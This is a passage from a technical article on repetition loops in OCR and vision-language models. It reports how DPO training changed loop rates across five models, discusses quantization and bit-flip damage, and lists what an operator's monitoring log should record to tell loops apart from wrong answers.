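| Model | Original | After training on transcriptions | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |

DPO lowered the loop rate in all five models, but most of the counts are small. On the 496-page test, Nanonets went from eight looping pages to one. A second table in the paper gives olmOCR-2-7B a final rate of 0.60 percent, a difference of one page. The evidence is stronger for Gemma, which went from 80 looping pages to 20. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, training on transcriptions made loops more common, and after DPO they were still more common than in the original model. DPO also lowered that model's transcription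 score from 0.819 to 0.793, while the other models' scores stayed about the same or rose.

The benefit survived mild quantization, as loop rates did not change when Cardoso and colleagues compressed the two best models to four or eight bits. For two- and three-bit weights, the closest evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training a quantized model on its own outputs made repetition much rarer. Such training can compensate for rounding errors because they stay the same, but it can't prepare a model for an unpredictable bit flip.

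### What a monitoring log should record

Accuracy can stay low even when the loop rate falls. In the precision-sensitive group, loop rescue recovered only 0.4 of the 7.3 points of accuracy lost to two-bit weights. Outputs with wrong answers rarely looped, so loop rescue left them unchanged.

Reloading correct weights, rerunning a request at 16 bits or repeating a faulty multiplication removes the damage from the calculation, but penalties, higher temperatures and early stopping do not. LoopGuard can delete corrupted cache entries if they are in the repetitive part, but it does not check for corruption or change the weights. Retraining reduces the effect of rounding without restoring the original values.

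An operator needs more than a count of loops to tell these cases apart.

| What to record | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|
| The repeated sequence, its length and where the detector reacted | Whether the alarm was a loop, a table or code |
| Whether an answer came first, and which remedy followed | Whether the model failed to find an answer or failed to stop |
| The precision of weights, activations and cache, the software version and the processor | Whether loops follow a particular format, update or device |
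| Checksum mismatches, infinite or NaN values, and a checksum of the stored weights | Whether a fault was temporary or is still in memory |
| All generated tokens, including discarded ones | Whether a remedy saves computation |
| A 16-bit model's answers to a random sample of the same requests | Whether errors remain after the loops disappear |

The random sample has to include requests that never triggered the detector. Suppose a damaged model loops on 20 percent of requests and gives wrong answers to another 15 percent. After the operator adds a penalty, it loops on 1 percent and gives wrong answers to 33 percent. The loop rate falls by 19 points, but the share of failed requests falls only from 35 to 34 percent.

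The log should keep the full text and sampling settings of each request that loops so that the operator can replay it. If the 16-bit model also loops from the original prompt, the damage may not be the cause. If it loops only when it continues the damaged model's text with a fresh cache, the damage probably helped start the loop but is no longer needed to sustain it. With random sampling, each replay needs several runs because a single run could loop or escape by chance.
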